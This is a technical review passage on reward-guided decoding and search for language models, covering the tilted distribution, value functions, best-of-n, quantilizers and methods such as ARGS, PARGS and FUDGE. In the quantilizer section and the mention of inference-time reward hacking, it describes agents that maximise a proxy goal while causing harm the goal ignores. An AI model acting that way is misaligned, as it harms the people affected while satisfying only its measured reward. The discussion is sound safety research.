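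The example assumes that the search considers both outcomes. In their default settings, Janner and colleagues kept only the most probable value for each part of the next state. This treats the most likely future as certain, which is not quite optimism, since a 51% chance of winning looks like a sure win but a 49% chance looks like a sure loss.

Villaflor and colleagues then tested the planner in a simple driving simulation. It drives a car behind another car that brakes hard half the time and speeds away otherwise, and it cannot predict which will happen. With default settings, the Trajectory Transformer never crashed, but it drove about as cautiously as plain imitation, earning a return of 58.8 compared with 58.0 for imitation. When the researchers loosened the filter on improbable predictions, the return rose to 67.3, but the planner began to crash and finished only 91.7% of runs safely.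 It sometimes picked a predicted future in which both cars kept going at full speed.

Villaflor and colleagues' remedy trains one model for the driver's behaviour and another for the world's response, then chooses the behaviour whose worst predicted outcome is best. It scored 78.5 without a crash, nearly matching the best controller in the training data. In a harder town-driving test, the Trajectory Transformer completed 89.0% of routes, plain imitation 95.3% and the new method 96.3%. Implicit Q-learning, which does no search, did best with 99.0%. Villaflor and colleagues suspect that optimism caused the Trajectory Transformer's lower completion rate, though the test didn't isolate its effect.

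Planning for the worst case makes sense in traffic but would often be too cautious in conversation. In the bottom row of the table, for example, it keeps the chatbot from asking a question that 90% of customers could answer.

Methods that condition on a return have a version of the same fault. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) describes a game with one safe action, which always gives a reward of 1, and two gambles. One of the gambles sometimes gives 1 but averages −2.5. Among recorded games that ended with a reward of 1, a third had used that gamble. A Decision Transformer conditioned on a return of 1 therefore chooses it a third of the time and averages −0.17. More data doesn't help, because the recordings do contain those lucky wins. In the experiment, its best average was −0.02, out of a possible 1.

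Paster and colleagues prove that conditioning on a goal is reliable only when knowing that a trajectory reached the goal reveals nothing extra about how the environment responded. A win that depended on luck doesn't meet this condition. Their own method groups trajectories so that the group label doesn't help predict the environment, then conditions on each group's average return. It scored 1.0 on the gambling game. At Connect Four with a randomised opponent, it scored 0.99, compared with 0.80 for the Decision Transformer. They name conversation as a real task with the same kind of randomness, but didn't test it.

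Prudencio, Maximo and Colombini (2022), in *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning*, write that it is generally difficult to tell good behaviour from lucky behaviour when learning from recordings, and they suggest using value functions to reason about averages. That advice carries over to language agents, provided the search averages over replies before it maximises over the agent's own actions.

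### Guided search for agents

Recent research agents handle the problem in two ways. *KARL* (2026) describes an agent that searches document collections. At each step the language model writes two candidate continuations, which may be search queries, summaries or final answers. A small value model estimates the probability of eventual success from each, and the agent continues with the one with the higher estimate. If the chosen continuation calls a tool, the real tool supplies the result.

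The value model scores a query before the result comes back, and it was trained on complete runs with all kinds of results. If its estimates are accurate, they already average over lucky and unlucky results, as in the middle row of the table. However, *KARL* reports that running several attempts in parallel and having the model combine their answers helped on every task in its benchmark, while the gains from value-guided search depended more on the task.

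*Seer* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) brings back a world model. The agent proposes several actions, a simulator predicts what each tool call would return, and a value estimator scores each simulated history. The agent executes only the highest-scoring action and records only the real response, so a simulated web page can influence one decision but is never used as evidence for the final answer. This process also restores replanning, which is absent when a model generates a single reply.

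An experiment on GAIA, a set of questions that require web research and other tools, shows how much depends on the response. These are the results for a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, with four candidates per step wherever there is a search:

| What the estimator can see | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No search | 13.6% |
| The proposed action only | 23.3% |
| The action and a simulated response | 29.1% |
| The action and the real response | 38.8% |

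The last version has to run every candidate's tool calls, including those of the candidates it discards. This is acceptable for web searches, apart from the cost, but impossible for messages to a customer. Simulating the calls recovered part of the benefit for this model. Scoring the action alone did worse than simulation on seven of eight models and tied on the other.

Seer predicts one response per candidate call, so it can't average out a lucky prediction. With more candidates, at least one is more likely to look better than it should. Zhou and colleagues warn about overvalued branches, and one mid-sized model's accuracy on GAIA fell from 62.1% with four candidates to 57.3% with 32, the same as with no search. But of the four candidate counts they tested, 32 was best or tied for best in 26 of 40 combinations of model and benchmark, and it raised Qwen3.5-4B's accuracy on GAIA to 41.7%.

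They also compared the estimator's choices with those of a stronger model that knew the correct answer. For the largest agent on GAIA, agreement fell from 25% with four candidates to 10% with 32. This drop is weaker evidence of bad ranking than it seems, because random choice among distinct candidates would produce 25% agreement with four and about 3% with 32. The 25% agreement with four candidates is more worrying, since it is no better than chance. None of these tests distinguishes a lucky simulated response from a plain scoring error, so they can't show how much of the damage optimism causes.

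### What "analogue" can fairly mean

Reward-guided decoding is analogous to value-augmented beam search because both leave a sequence model's weights unchanged, draw plausible continuations from it, and use an estimate of future reward to choose which ones to keep. Translation researchers were using the idea four years before the Trajectory Transformer, so the text method did not come from the planning one. Success on simulated robots is weak evidence about chatbots, because the robots earned rewards along the way and corrected their predictions at every step.

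The AntMaze planner and blockwise decoding are the most alike, because both use a separate value function to choose among likely continuations. Tokenwise sampling is the least like the planner, because it neither ranks by value alone nor maximises. For a single reply, "search guided by a value function" describes the shared method fairly, but "planning" is a stretch because there is no outside world to plan for. "Planning" is the right word for an agent that has to wait for an answer, and the search must then distinguish the agent's own choices from everyone else's.

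## The distribution that reward guidance aims for, and best-of-n as an approximation

Fine-tuning with a KL penalty and guidance during decoding have the same ideal result, which is the tilted distribution. It gives each response y to a prompt x the probability

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(λ × r(x, y)) / Z

where Z is the sum of the numerators over all possible responses and makes the probabilities add up to 1. One extra point of reward multiplies a response's weight by exp(λ). A constant added to the reward of every response to a prompt cancels out. Doubling every reward has the same effect as doubling λ. A response that the base model can never produce keeps a probability of zero, however high its reward.

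### Why this distribution is the optimum

The penalised objective is λ × (average reward) − KL(π ‖ π_ref). Both terms are averages over responses drawn from π, so they combine into one:

average of [ λ × r(x, y) + log π_ref(y | x) − log π(y | x) ]

By the definition of π*, the first two terms in the brackets equal log π*(y | x) + log Z. Substituting them gives

objective = log Z − KL(π ‖ π*)

Z doesn't depend on π. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the tilted distribution is the unique optimum, with a score of log Z. In the earlier yes-or-no case with λ = 1, Z is 0.5 × e + 0.5 = 1.859, so the best score is log 1.859 = 0.620.

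Any other policy scores lower than π* by exactly its KL divergence from π*. In *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025) therefore treat maximising the objective and sampling from the tilted distribution as the same task.

A developer can train the weights until the model matches π*, or keep the weights frozen and use a decoder that samples from π*. The two systems' outputs would be indistinguishable if the trained network can represent π*, the optimiser finds it, and the decoder has exact information about the consequences of each token.

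Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Q♯*, describe a task where fine-tuning and value-guided decoding gave very different results. A language model receives the edges of a star-shaped graph with d arms and has to write the path from the centre to a given node. Ordinary next-token training teaches the model to pick an arm at random, which is right one time in d. Two fine-tuning methods, REINFORCE and a variant of DPO, never beat that rate, and DPO itself fell to zero. Decoding guided by a value function was almost always right. The researchers suspect that the shortcut of picking an arm at random is hard to unlearn once it is in the weights. This is one artificial task, but it shows that methods with the same optimum can perform very differently in practice.

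### The exact rule for choosing a token

There are too many possible responses to list them all and compute Z. A language model writes one token at a time, so a decoder needs the next-token probabilities of π*.

These follow from the total probability that π* gives to all responses beginning with a certain prefix. That total is π_ref(prefix) × W(prefix) / Z, where W(prefix) is the exact prefix value, the average of exp(λ × reward) over the base model's completions of the prefix. Dividing the total for the prefix plus one more token by the total for the prefix alone gives

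π*(token | prefix) = π_ref(token | prefix) × W(prefix + token) / W(prefix)

The decoder multiplies each token's base probability by the exact value of the prefix ending in that token, renormalises, and samples. Doing this for every token in the response produces a sample from π* in a single pass. The rule is also consistent with the formula for extracting a value estimate from a DPO model, because the value in that formula is log W divided by λ.

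### Why the average reward is not enough

The tokenwise methods of Mudgal and colleagues and of Han and colleagues instead use the weight exp(λ × V), where V is the average reward of a prefix's completions. This mean-reward rule averages the rewards before exponentiating, whereas the exact rule exponentiates each reward before averaging.

A small example shows the effect of the order. Suppose the base model begins with token A or token B, each with probability 0.5. A always leads to a response with reward 0.5. B leads equally often to a response with reward 0 and one with reward 1. With λ = 4, the numbers are:

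| First token | Average reward | exp(4 × average reward) | Average of exp(4 × reward) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 7.4 | 7.4 |
| B | 0.5 | 7.4 | 27.8 |

The two tokens have the same mean reward, so the mean-reward rule picks B with probability 0.50. The exact rule picks B with probability 27.8 / (27.8 + 7.4) = 0.79. After B, both rules choose the good ending 98% of the time, because under both, the value of a finished response is its reward. The expected reward is 0.74 under the mean-reward rule and 0.88 under the exact rule.

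The average reward undervalues B because it ignores the steering still to come, which makes B worth almost 1.

Mudgal and colleagues' mean-reward rule is the exact optimum of an objective they define for a single token. That objective is λ times the gain in average reward if the base model writes everything afterwards, minus the KL divergence for that token. They call this objective "more restrictive" than the one for whole responses behind RLHF and DPO.

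Han and colleagues go further, claiming in Proposition 3.1 that the mean-reward rule has the highest expected reward of any policy whose KL divergence from the base model stays under a limit. The example contradicts this. With λ = 4, the mean-reward rule has a KL divergence of 0.30 and an expected reward of 0.74, while the tilted distribution with λ = 2.4 has the same KL divergence and an expected reward of 0.77.

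The derivation in the paper's appendix treats the choice at each step separately, ignoring how steering one token affects the value of steering the others. It also ends with a multiplier that may differ between prefixes, while the proposition uses a single one. Varying the multiplier doesn't help in the example, because A and B have the same average reward and therefore stay tied under any multiplier. The rule's reward therefore never exceeds 0.75, while the tilted distribution's reward approaches 1 as λ grows. These problems don't undermine the method's measured results, which don't depend on the proposition.

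Zhou and colleagues give a starker example. The left branch of a tree always gives a reward of 0.1, while the right branch gives 1 with probability 0.05 and otherwise 0. The right branch's average is only 0.05, so as λ grows the mean-reward rule always takes the left branch and earns 0.1. The exact rule always takes the right branch and reaches the ending with reward 1.

They also argue that the mean-reward rule can drift further from the base model, but they count only the choice between left and right when computing the exact rule's drift. Picking the 5% ending adds another log 20, or about 3.0. If the base model goes left and right equally often, the exact rule has the larger KL divergence, 3.7 against 0.7, and gets much more reward by drifting further. The mean-reward rule drifts further only if the base model picks the left branch less than a twentieth as often as the right.

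### How much the difference matters in practice

When λ is small, the two rules nearly agree, because dividing log W by λ gives roughly the average reward plus λ/2 times the variance of the reward. The gap between them therefore depends on how strong the guidance is and how uncertain the outcome is. Mathematics problems with strong guidance are a hard case for the mean-reward rule, because an answer earns either 1 or 0.

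Zhou and colleagues compared the rules on primary-school word problems (GSM8K) and competition problems (MATH). Their method, Q♯, learns the distribution of rewards after each prefix and computes the exact weight from it.

| Base model and test | Base accuracy | Mean-reward rule | Q♯ | KL, mean-reward rule | KL, Q♯ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, GSM8K | 69.1% | 77.8% | 78.4% | 6.4 | 2.7 |
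| Llama 3 8B, MATH | 25.4% | 24.9% | 27.1% | 15.3 | 7.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 82.9% | 84.5% | 85.1% | 7.4 | 3.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH | 43.9% | 45.3% | 46.7% | 26.8 | 8.7 |

Q♯'s gains in accuracy over the mean-reward rule are small, between 0.6 and 2.2 points, and may not come from the difference in rules. Q♯ also uses a different training loss and gathers a second round of data with the guided model. In the paper's tests on held-out problems, those two features together added 2.1 points on GSM8K and 3.1 on MATH.

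The difference in drift is larger, and the formulas plausibly explain it. Suppose one token leads to a correct answer 90% of the time and another 50%. With λ = 10, the setting used for Q♯, the exact rule favours the better token by a factor of 1.8, the ratio of the success rates. The mean-reward rule favours it by exp(10 × 0.4), or 55. Raising λ further leaves the exact factor at 1.8 but makes the mean-reward factor grow without limit. Zhou and colleagues observed this sensitivity on GSM8K, where strong guidance with the mean-reward rule eventually pushed accuracy below the base model's.

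### Best-of-n

Best-of-n needs no prefix values, because it scores only finished responses.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give its exact distribution. If no two responses have the same reward, best-of-n returns y with probability

F(y)^n − F⁻(y)^n

F(y) is the probability that one draw from the base model scores no higher than y, and F⁻(y) is the probability that it scores strictly lower. The formula holds because the winner scores no higher than y only if all n draws do.

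In the three-response example, the responses have base probabilities of 0.25, 0.50 and 0.25, in order of reward. Best-of-2 returns them with probabilities of 0.06, 0.50 and 0.44, for an expected reward of 0.69. A few more draws bring it close to the optimum:

| Method | Probability of B | Expected reward | KL from the base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Best-of-2 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.16 |
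| Mean-reward rule, λ = 4 | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.30 |
| Best-of-5 | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.67 |
| Exact rule, λ = 4 | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.66 |

Best-of-5 achieves the same reward as the exact rule with only slightly more drift, and it doesn't need a value function. The example makes best-of-n look unusually good, because the best response comes up one time in four.

Still, best-of-n does well on real problems. Zhou and colleagues used the scorer they had trained for Q♯ to pick the best of eight finished answers from the unguided model. On MATH with Llama 3.1 8B, this raised accuracy from 43.9% to 54.0%, while guiding every token with the same kind of scorer reached 46.7%. On GSM8K with Llama 3 8B, best-of-8 reached 85.9% and guidance reached 78.4%. Best-of-8 requires eight answers instead of one, so these comparisons are not at equal compute.

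The results also show how far a learned approximation can fall short of the theory. With exact values, Q♯ would score at least as well as the base model on the penalised objective, since it could always leave the base model unchanged. With λ = 10, the unguided model scores 10 × 0.439 = 4.4 on MATH, and best-of-8 scores at least 4.2. Q♯ improves accuracy by only 2.8 percentage points over the unguided model, with a KL of 8.7, so it scores 10 × 0.467 − 8.7 = −4.0. This assumes that the reported KL is the total for a response, as in the paper's objective.

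### How far best-of-n drifts

The figure for best-of-8 comes from a general bound:

KL(best-of-n ‖ π_ref) ≤ log n − (n − 1)/n

The bound comes from comparing how the base model and best-of-n distribute u, the fraction of the base model's draws that have lower reward than a given response. The base model spreads u evenly between 0 and 1, while best-of-n gives it a density of n × u^(n−1), which is concentrated near 1. The KL divergence between those two densities is exactly log n − (n − 1)/n, so the bound is 1.2 for n = 8, 3.6 for n = 100 and 5.9 for n = 1,000.

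For years, papers used this expression as the exact KL divergence. Beirami and colleagues proved that it is only an upper bound. If a model has two equally likely outputs, the divergence can't exceed log 2, or about 0.69, while the formula grows without bound as n increases. The formula is accurate when each response is so improbable that the n draws rarely include the same one twice. This is usually true of long text but often not of short answers.

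The density also explains why best-of-n resembles the tilted distribution, since u^(n−1) decays almost exactly exponentially just below the top of the ranking. If a response's reward is its rank u, best-of-10 has an expected reward of 0.909 and a KL divergence of 1.403, while the tilted distribution reaches the same expected reward with a KL divergence of 1.398.

However, best-of-n uses only the order of the rewards, not their size. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) gives an example with three outputs of probability 0.75, 0.20 and 0.05, and rewards of 0.016, 0.164 and 0.820. The third output is far better than the second, but best-of-n would choose it just as often if it were only slightly better. Best-of-10 has an expected reward of 0.42 with a KL divergence of 1.23. The tilted distribution, which takes the size of the gap into account, has an expected reward of 0.53 at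 the same KL divergence.

### A limit on every output

Best-of-n can't make any set of outputs more than n times as likely as it is under the base model, a limit that the KL bound doesn't capture. To return a response from a set, best-of-n must draw at least one response from that set. If the base model produces a response in the set with probability p, the chance of drawing at least one in n samples is at most n × p.

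This holds for any reward model. If the base model gives dangerous instructions once in a million responses, best-of-100 gives them at most once in ten thousand, even if the reward model always scores them highest. This limit applies to each response, so a service that answers millions of prompts could still give some dangerous instructions.

A KL limit protects against rare events much less than best-of-n's cap on how much any output's probability can grow. The KL bound for best-of-10 is 1.40 nats. Another policy could stay within that limit while raising a one-in-a-million output to 10%, because its KL divergence from the base model could be only about 1.06 nats. Best-of-10 can raise that output's probability to at most ten in a million.

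Jessica Taylor designed quantilizers (2016) around the same kind of guarantee. *New paper* (2015), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes the worry behind them. An agent that maximises a goal may cause harm that the goal doesn't account for, like a trader that makes money without regard to whether it crashes the market. A quantilizer ranks the actions of a base distribution by utility and picks at random from the top fraction q. Actions in that fraction become 1/q times as likely, and all others get probability zero. The expected harm that the utility function overlooks is therefore at most 1/q times what the base distribution would cause.

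The LessWrong post *When to use quantilization* explains that Taylor proved no policy gets more utility than a quantilizer if no action may become more than 1/q times as likely as under the base model. Best-of-n satisfies this limit with 1/q = n but gets less utility than the limit allows. With a limit of ten, a quantilizer's choice is on average at the 95th percentile of the base model's draws, while best-of-10's is at the 91st.

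The order reverses when the constraint is KL divergence. A quantilizer with the same KL divergence as best-of-10 would have to choose from the top quarter and would average the 88th percentile. Which method is safer therefore depends on whether the concern is rare disasters or general deterioration. A quantilizer is easy to build for a language model by drawing 100 responses and returning a random one of the best ten. This also keeps the probability of every set of outputs to at most ten times its base probability.

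If the reward has a known range, the tilted distribution also limits how much any response's probability can grow. The maximum factor is exp(λ × range), which is about 55 for λ = 4 and rewards between 0 and 1. A learned reward model often has no fixed range, so no such limit is known in advance. The limit matters because rewards are proxies, and true quality can decline as n or λ grows.

### Closer approximations

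Unlike ordinary best-of-n, **soft best-of-n** takes the size of the rewards into account. It draws n responses and picks one at random, with probability proportional to exp(λ × reward). With λ = 0 it samples from the base model, and as λ grows it approaches ordinary best-of-n. If λ stays fixed and n grows, it converges to the tilted distribution.

For rewards between 0 and 1, *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* proves that

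KL(π* ‖ soft best-of-n) ≤ sinh²(λ/2) / n

Here λ is the guidance strength, while the paper uses the letter for its inverse, a temperature. The error shrinks in proportion to 1/n, and the paper shows that no better rate is possible in general. But the bound's numerator grows roughly like exp(λ)/4, so guaranteeing a divergence of 0.1 takes 132 draws with λ = 4 and about 55,000 with λ = 10. Particular cases can take far fewer, as in the three-response example, where a sharper version of the bound guarantees the same divergence with 15 draws for λ = 4.

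**Best-of-Poisson**, by Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, randomises the number of draws instead. It takes a number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, adds one, and runs best-of-n with the result. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the reward u of the chosen response has the density

(μu + 1) × exp(μ × (u − 1))

The exponential appears because best-of-n contributes a power of u for each n, and Poisson weights make these powers sum to an exponential. The remaining factor changes slowly. At the same expected reward, the KL divergence is at most 0.007 higher than that of the tilted distribution.

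Khalaf and colleagues call the method an inference-time approximation to RLHF that lets a developer change the strength of optimisation without training another model. The approximation relies heavily on the assumption that rewards are evenly spread. The researchers say this assumption loses little generality, since a developer can convert rewards to ranks, but the conversion discards the sizes of the gaps between rewards. The result approximates RLHF on the ranks, which may be quite different from RLHF on the original rewards. On ranks, ordinary best-of-n is already close, with an excess of 0.02 for n = 2 and 0.005 for n = 10. Best-of-Poisson mainly adds the ability to adjust the strength of optimisation continuously, whereas best-of-n can adjust it only in whole steps of n.

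**Guided Speculative Inference** tries to cut the cost. Drawing many responses from a large model is slow, and Geuter, Mroueh and Alvarez-Melis (2025), in *Guided Speculative Inference for Efficient Test-Time Alignment of LLMs*, let a small draft model write most of them. For each step of a mathematical solution, the method works as follows:

1. The draft model writes n candidate steps.
2. A reward model scores each step, and the large model computes how probable it finds the step. This takes one pass over the text, which is much faster than writing it.
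3. The program adjusts each reward by adding (1/λ) × log(large model's probability / draft model's probability).
4. It picks a candidate by soft best-of-n on the adjusted rewards.
5. If the chosen candidate's adjusted reward is below a threshold, the program discards it, and the large model writes n candidates of its own for another round of soft best-of-n.

The adjustment corrects for differences between the draft model's probabilities and the large model's. If the draft model writes a step twice as often as the large model would, the adjustment halves that step's weight. With enough candidates, the chosen steps follow the large model's tilted distribution, provided the draft model can produce every step the large model can.

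Geuter and colleagues tested their method on five sets of reasoning problems, pairing draft models of about 1.5 billion parameters with large models of 7 or 14 billion. The method was more accurate than soft best-of-n with the draft model alone and sometimes more accurate than soft best-of-n with the large model. It took up to 28% less time.

The theoretical guarantee covers steps 1 to 4 but not the threshold, which Geuter and colleagues added because it improved results. It also needs an impractical number of candidates. Even with a draft model identical to the large one, the formula requires more than 28,000 candidates per step to guarantee a divergence of at most 0.1 with λ = 4 and rewards up to 1.

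The guarantee also applies to each step of a solution separately. If the reward model scores a partial solution by its average chance of success, even perfect sampling at every step only applies the mean-reward rule to longer pieces of text. In the three-response example, with A and B as first steps, this method would choose B half the time. To sample from the tilted distribution over whole solutions, the score would have to be log W divided by λ.

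### What sampling can't find

The inequality that limits how often best-of-n returns rare bad outputs also limits how often it returns rare good ones. If the base model solves a problem once in a million attempts, best-of-1,000 has at most a 0.1% chance of solving it, even with a perfect reward model. Reaching a 50% chance would take about 693,000 draws. Soft best-of-n and Best-of-Poisson have the same limitation because they also choose only from outputs sampled from the base model.

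Choosing in stages relaxes the limit. In blockwise decoding with K candidates per block, each block can become up to K times as likely, so with K = 4 and eight blocks, a response can become up to 4⁸, or about 65,000, times as likely after only 32 sampled blocks. Mudgal and colleagues report matching the reward of best-of-n with up to ten times fewer candidates. Multiplying across blocks also weakens the safety guarantee, and their bound on the KL divergence grows in proportion to the number of blocks.

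An example by Rohatgi and colleagues shows how wide the gap can become. The base model writes random strings of the letters a, b and c, and a string is acceptable only if it contains no c. About one in 3,300 strings of 20 letters is acceptable, and about one in 4 × 10¹⁷ strings of 100 letters. A decoder with exact prefix values would give c zero weight at every position, so its first string would be acceptable at any length. The values are easy to work out for this rule, but computing them exactly is intractable for most rewards, so a decoder has to rely on estimates.

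## Scoring unfinished text: reward models and value functions

A decoder that steers token by token has to score text that breaks off mid-sentence. Suppose the prompt asks whether 91 is prime and the response so far reads "No, because 91 =". This is useless as a finished answer but an excellent start, because the base model will probably continue with "7 × 13". A value function predicts the reward of the completed response, so it should give this prefix a high score. A reward model trained only on finished responses may not, because it wasn't trained to score prefixes. Papers use the phrase "reward guidance" for decoding with either kind of model.

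### A finished-response scorer applied to prefixes

Khanov, Burapacheep and Li (2024), in *ARGS*, applied an ordinary reward model directly to prefixes. At each step their decoder takes the base model's k most probable tokens, appends each one to the prefix, runs the reward model on the result and computes

score(token) = base model's score for the token + λ × r(prompt, prefix + token)

The greedy version then keeps the token with the highest score. The base model was LLaMA-7B, fine-tuned on the preferred responses in HH-RLHF, a dataset of human judgements about helpfulness and harmlessness. The reward model was trained only on finished responses from the same dataset, using the Bradley-Terry loss, and picked the preferred response in 74.6% of held-out pairs.

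With λ = 1.5 and ten candidates per token, the average reward was 19.56% higher than with plain greedy decoding, as scored by the same reward model that guided the decoding. That percentage means little, because the zero point of a Bradley-Terry reward is arbitrary. The average rose by about 1.1 points, from roughly 5.7 to 6.9, and subtracting 5 from every score would make the same rise a gain of about 150%.

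In a separate check, GPT-4 compared responses to 300 prompts. ARGS won or tied 64% of comparisons with greedy decoding, but only 54% of those with top-k sampling, which draws at random from the most probable tokens. Because these figures include ties, ARGS beat top-k sampling more often than it lost only if fewer than about 9% of those comparisons were ties.

Raising the weight λ past a certain point lowered the average reward. The decoder was meant to increase this same score, so the drop was not over-optimisation in the usual sense. Khanov and colleagues suspect that a high weight favours short-term reward, meaning that a prefix's score did not reliably predict the score of the finished response.

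Deng and Raffel (2023), in *Reward-Augmented Decoding*, use nearly the same decoding rule with a differently trained scorer. They fine-tuned GPT-2 Small on text with human labels, such as two million online comments rated for toxicity from 0 to 1. The scorer produces a number after every token, and the loss compares each number with the label of the whole text:

loss = [ 1 × (s₁ − label)² + 2 × (s₂ − label)² + … + L × (s_L − label)² ] / (1 + 2 + … + L)

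Here s_t is the score after t tokens and L is the length of the text. The scorer learns to predict the label that texts with a given opening tend to get, so it is a kind of value function. But it has learned from how human commenters continue a sentence, and the base model may continue it differently.

Deng and Raffel had GPT-2 Large continue prompts that can lead to toxic text, and measured toxicity with a separate classifier. Their method had the lowest average maximum toxicity of the methods they compared, including ones that retrain the language model. The continuations were at most 20 tokens long, so the scorer didn't have to predict far ahead. The small scorer also processes text from left to right and can reuse its computation for the prefix. It added about 3% to the computation needed for decoding with a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model, but decoding with GPT-2 Large took 3.4 times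 as much computation as it did without the scorer.

### What full-response training leaves open

Rashid and colleagues prove (Theorem 1) that a reward model trained with the Bradley-Terry loss on full responses may assign arbitrary scores to prefixes. The loss contains only the scores of finished responses, so changing the score of a prefix doesn't change the loss.

In an extreme example, the reward model gives every prefix a score of zero and every finished response its correct reward. It fits the training data perfectly, but during decoding it adds zero to every candidate token's score, so the base model's probabilities don't change until the last token.

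In this example, when the decoder stops also depends on the reward's arbitrary zero point. Whenever the base model could end its response, stopping earns the full reward and continuing earns zero. Adding ten points to the reward of every finished response would leave the Bradley-Terry loss unchanged but make this decoder stop almost as soon as it could.

The theorem is about what the loss guarantees, and real networks usually do better than the extreme case. They use the same weights for prefixes and finished responses, so some of what they learn about one carries over to the other. In Rashid and colleagues' own summarisation test, ARGS scored 1.57 on a separate reward model, compared with −0.11 for unguided sampling. They extend their criticism to Reward-Augmented Decoding, but the theorem doesn't cover that method, because the method's loss includes every prefix.

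### Training on pairs of prefixes

Their remedy, PARGS, keeps the Bradley-Terry loss and applies it to prefixes. If people preferred one response to another, the first i tokens of the preferred response count as preferred to the first i tokens of the rejected one:

loss for length i = −log σ( r(x, first i tokens of preferred) − r(x, first i tokens of rejected) )

These labels are noisy because the annotators compared whole responses, not prefixes. When two responses open with the same words, for example, their identical prefixes get opposite labels. The noise should average out with enough data, and Rashid and colleagues state that σ(difference in score) then equals the probability that the first prefix belongs to the preferred response.

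That can't always hold. Suppose three openings each have three equally likely endings, with quality 2, 4 or 9 for the first opening, 1, 6 or 8 for the second, and 3, 5 or 7 for the third, and people always prefer the better response. Then the first opening beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first, each five times in nine. No set of scores can reproduce this cycle, and the best fit gives all three openings the same score. The scores are still tied to real outcomes, which is a clear improvement on training that leaves them unconstrained.

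A gap remains even when the scores fit perfectly. For each length i, they define a tilted distribution over prefixes of that length, which Rashid and colleagues write as a separate RLHF policy. Their Theorem 3 shows that the decoder's next-token probabilities are proportional to

π_i(prefix + token) / π_(i−1)(prefix)

The two policies come from different objectives, so the decoder doesn't sample from the tilted distribution for full responses. If both policies came from a single distribution over full responses, this ratio would be an ordinary conditional probability.

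In the earlier three-response example, opening A always leads to a reward of 0.5, and B leads equally often to 0 or 1. A's reward is higher than that of one of B's endings and lower than that of the other, so the two openings get the same score. The decoder therefore chooses B half the time, while the tilted distribution with λ = 4 chooses it 79% of the time. Rashid and colleagues call the ratio a necessary trade-off, because computing the exact next-token probabilities would mean summing over every possible completion. "Necessary" is too strong, since a network can learn to estimate that sum.

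They tested PARGS on Reddit summaries with GPT-2 Large, on dialogue with Llama 2 7B and on the UltraFeedback prompts with Zephyr-7B. A separate full-response reward model did the scoring, and higher is better:

| Method | Summaries | Dialogue | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unguided top-k sampling | −0.11 | −1.42 | −0.18 |
| Controlled Decoding (regression version) | 0.32 | −1.08 | −0.04 |
| ARGS | 1.57 | −0.97 | 0.01 |
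| PARGS, greedy | 2.06 | −0.97 | 0.21 |
| PARGS, sampled | 2.36 | −0.88 | 0.21 |
| Best-of-10 | 2.20 | 0.17 | 1.15 |
| DPO | 0.81 | −0.79 | −0.57 |
| PPO | 2.41 | not reported | not reported |

On summaries, PARGS matched PPO (proximal policy optimisation), the usual reinforcement-learning algorithm for RLHF, without changing the language model's weights. But ARGS decodes greedily, so the fair test of the new training is to compare ARGS with greedy PARGS. The gaps between them are 0.49, 0 and 0.20. With 100 responses per method, no gap is as large as twice its standard error if the samples are independent.

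Best-of-10 scored far higher than PARGS on dialogue and UltraFeedback, and GPT-4 also preferred its responses on both. But it added nine times the base model's computation, while PARGS added 0.47 times with Llama 2 7B and 4.3 times with the much smaller GPT-2 Large.

### Predicting how the text will end

PARGS learns from the responses in a preference dataset. A value function in the strict sense predicts what the base model itself will go on to write. Yang and Klein (2021), in *FUDGE*, came close to this with a classifier that reads a prefix and estimates the probability that the finished text will have some attribute, such as formality. Every prefix of a training text carries the label of the whole text. By Bayes' rule,

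P(token | prefix, attribute) ∝ P(token | prefix) × P(attribute | prefix + token)

so the decoder multiplies the base model's probability for each token by the classifier's estimate and renormalises. With a perfect classifier, this produces exactly the base model's own distribution over texts that have the attribute. It is also the limit of the tilted distribution when success earns 1, failure earns 0 and λ grows without bound.

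Yang and Klein tested the method on poetry. Given the first line of a couplet from a Shakespeare sonnet, the model had to write a second line that rhymed, kept to iambic pentameter (ten syllables with alternating stress) and ended a sentence. In one case the line had to rhyme with "fear". After seven syllables, "clear" would have rhymed but left the line two syllables short. The decoder wrote "pretty" first, so that "clear" landed on the tenth syllable. A scorer that checked only whether the text so far rhymed would not have favored "pretty" over "clear" at that point.

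The guided model met all three conditions (metre, rhyme and sentence ending) in 44% of its couplets. The base model never did, and a version fine-tuned for the task did in 21%. Shakespeare's lines passed 45% of the time, which mostly shows how narrow the automatic checker was. Yang and Klein trained the classifiers on ten million passages generated by the base model, almost none of which were correct couplets. Each classifier learned one condition, and the decoder combined them. Grammar scores fell from 0.52 to 0.44 with guidance.

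### Three training targets for a value function

Mudgal and colleagues adapted FUDGE from yes-or-no attributes to numerical rewards. The base model writes a response, the reward model scores it, and the value function V learns to predict that score from every prefix:

loss = ½ × sum over prefixes of ( V(prefix) − r(finished response) )²

This version is called CD-FUDGE. The reward of a single response is a noisy signal of how well a prefix tends to turn out, but predicting the average reward minimizes squared error, so with enough samples V approaches the base model's mean reward from that prefix. This works only if the base model wrote the responses. If V is trained on text from another source, it estimates the mean reward of that source's completions instead.

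Their other method, CD-Q, replaces the final reward with a target one token ahead:

target(prefix) = sum over tokens of π_ref(token | prefix) × V(prefix + token)

For a finished response, the target is the reward. The loss is again the squared difference between V and the target, and each update treats the target as fixed. The formula is a Bellman equation, the basic relation of dynamic programming. During training, information about the reward spreads backwards from the ends of responses.

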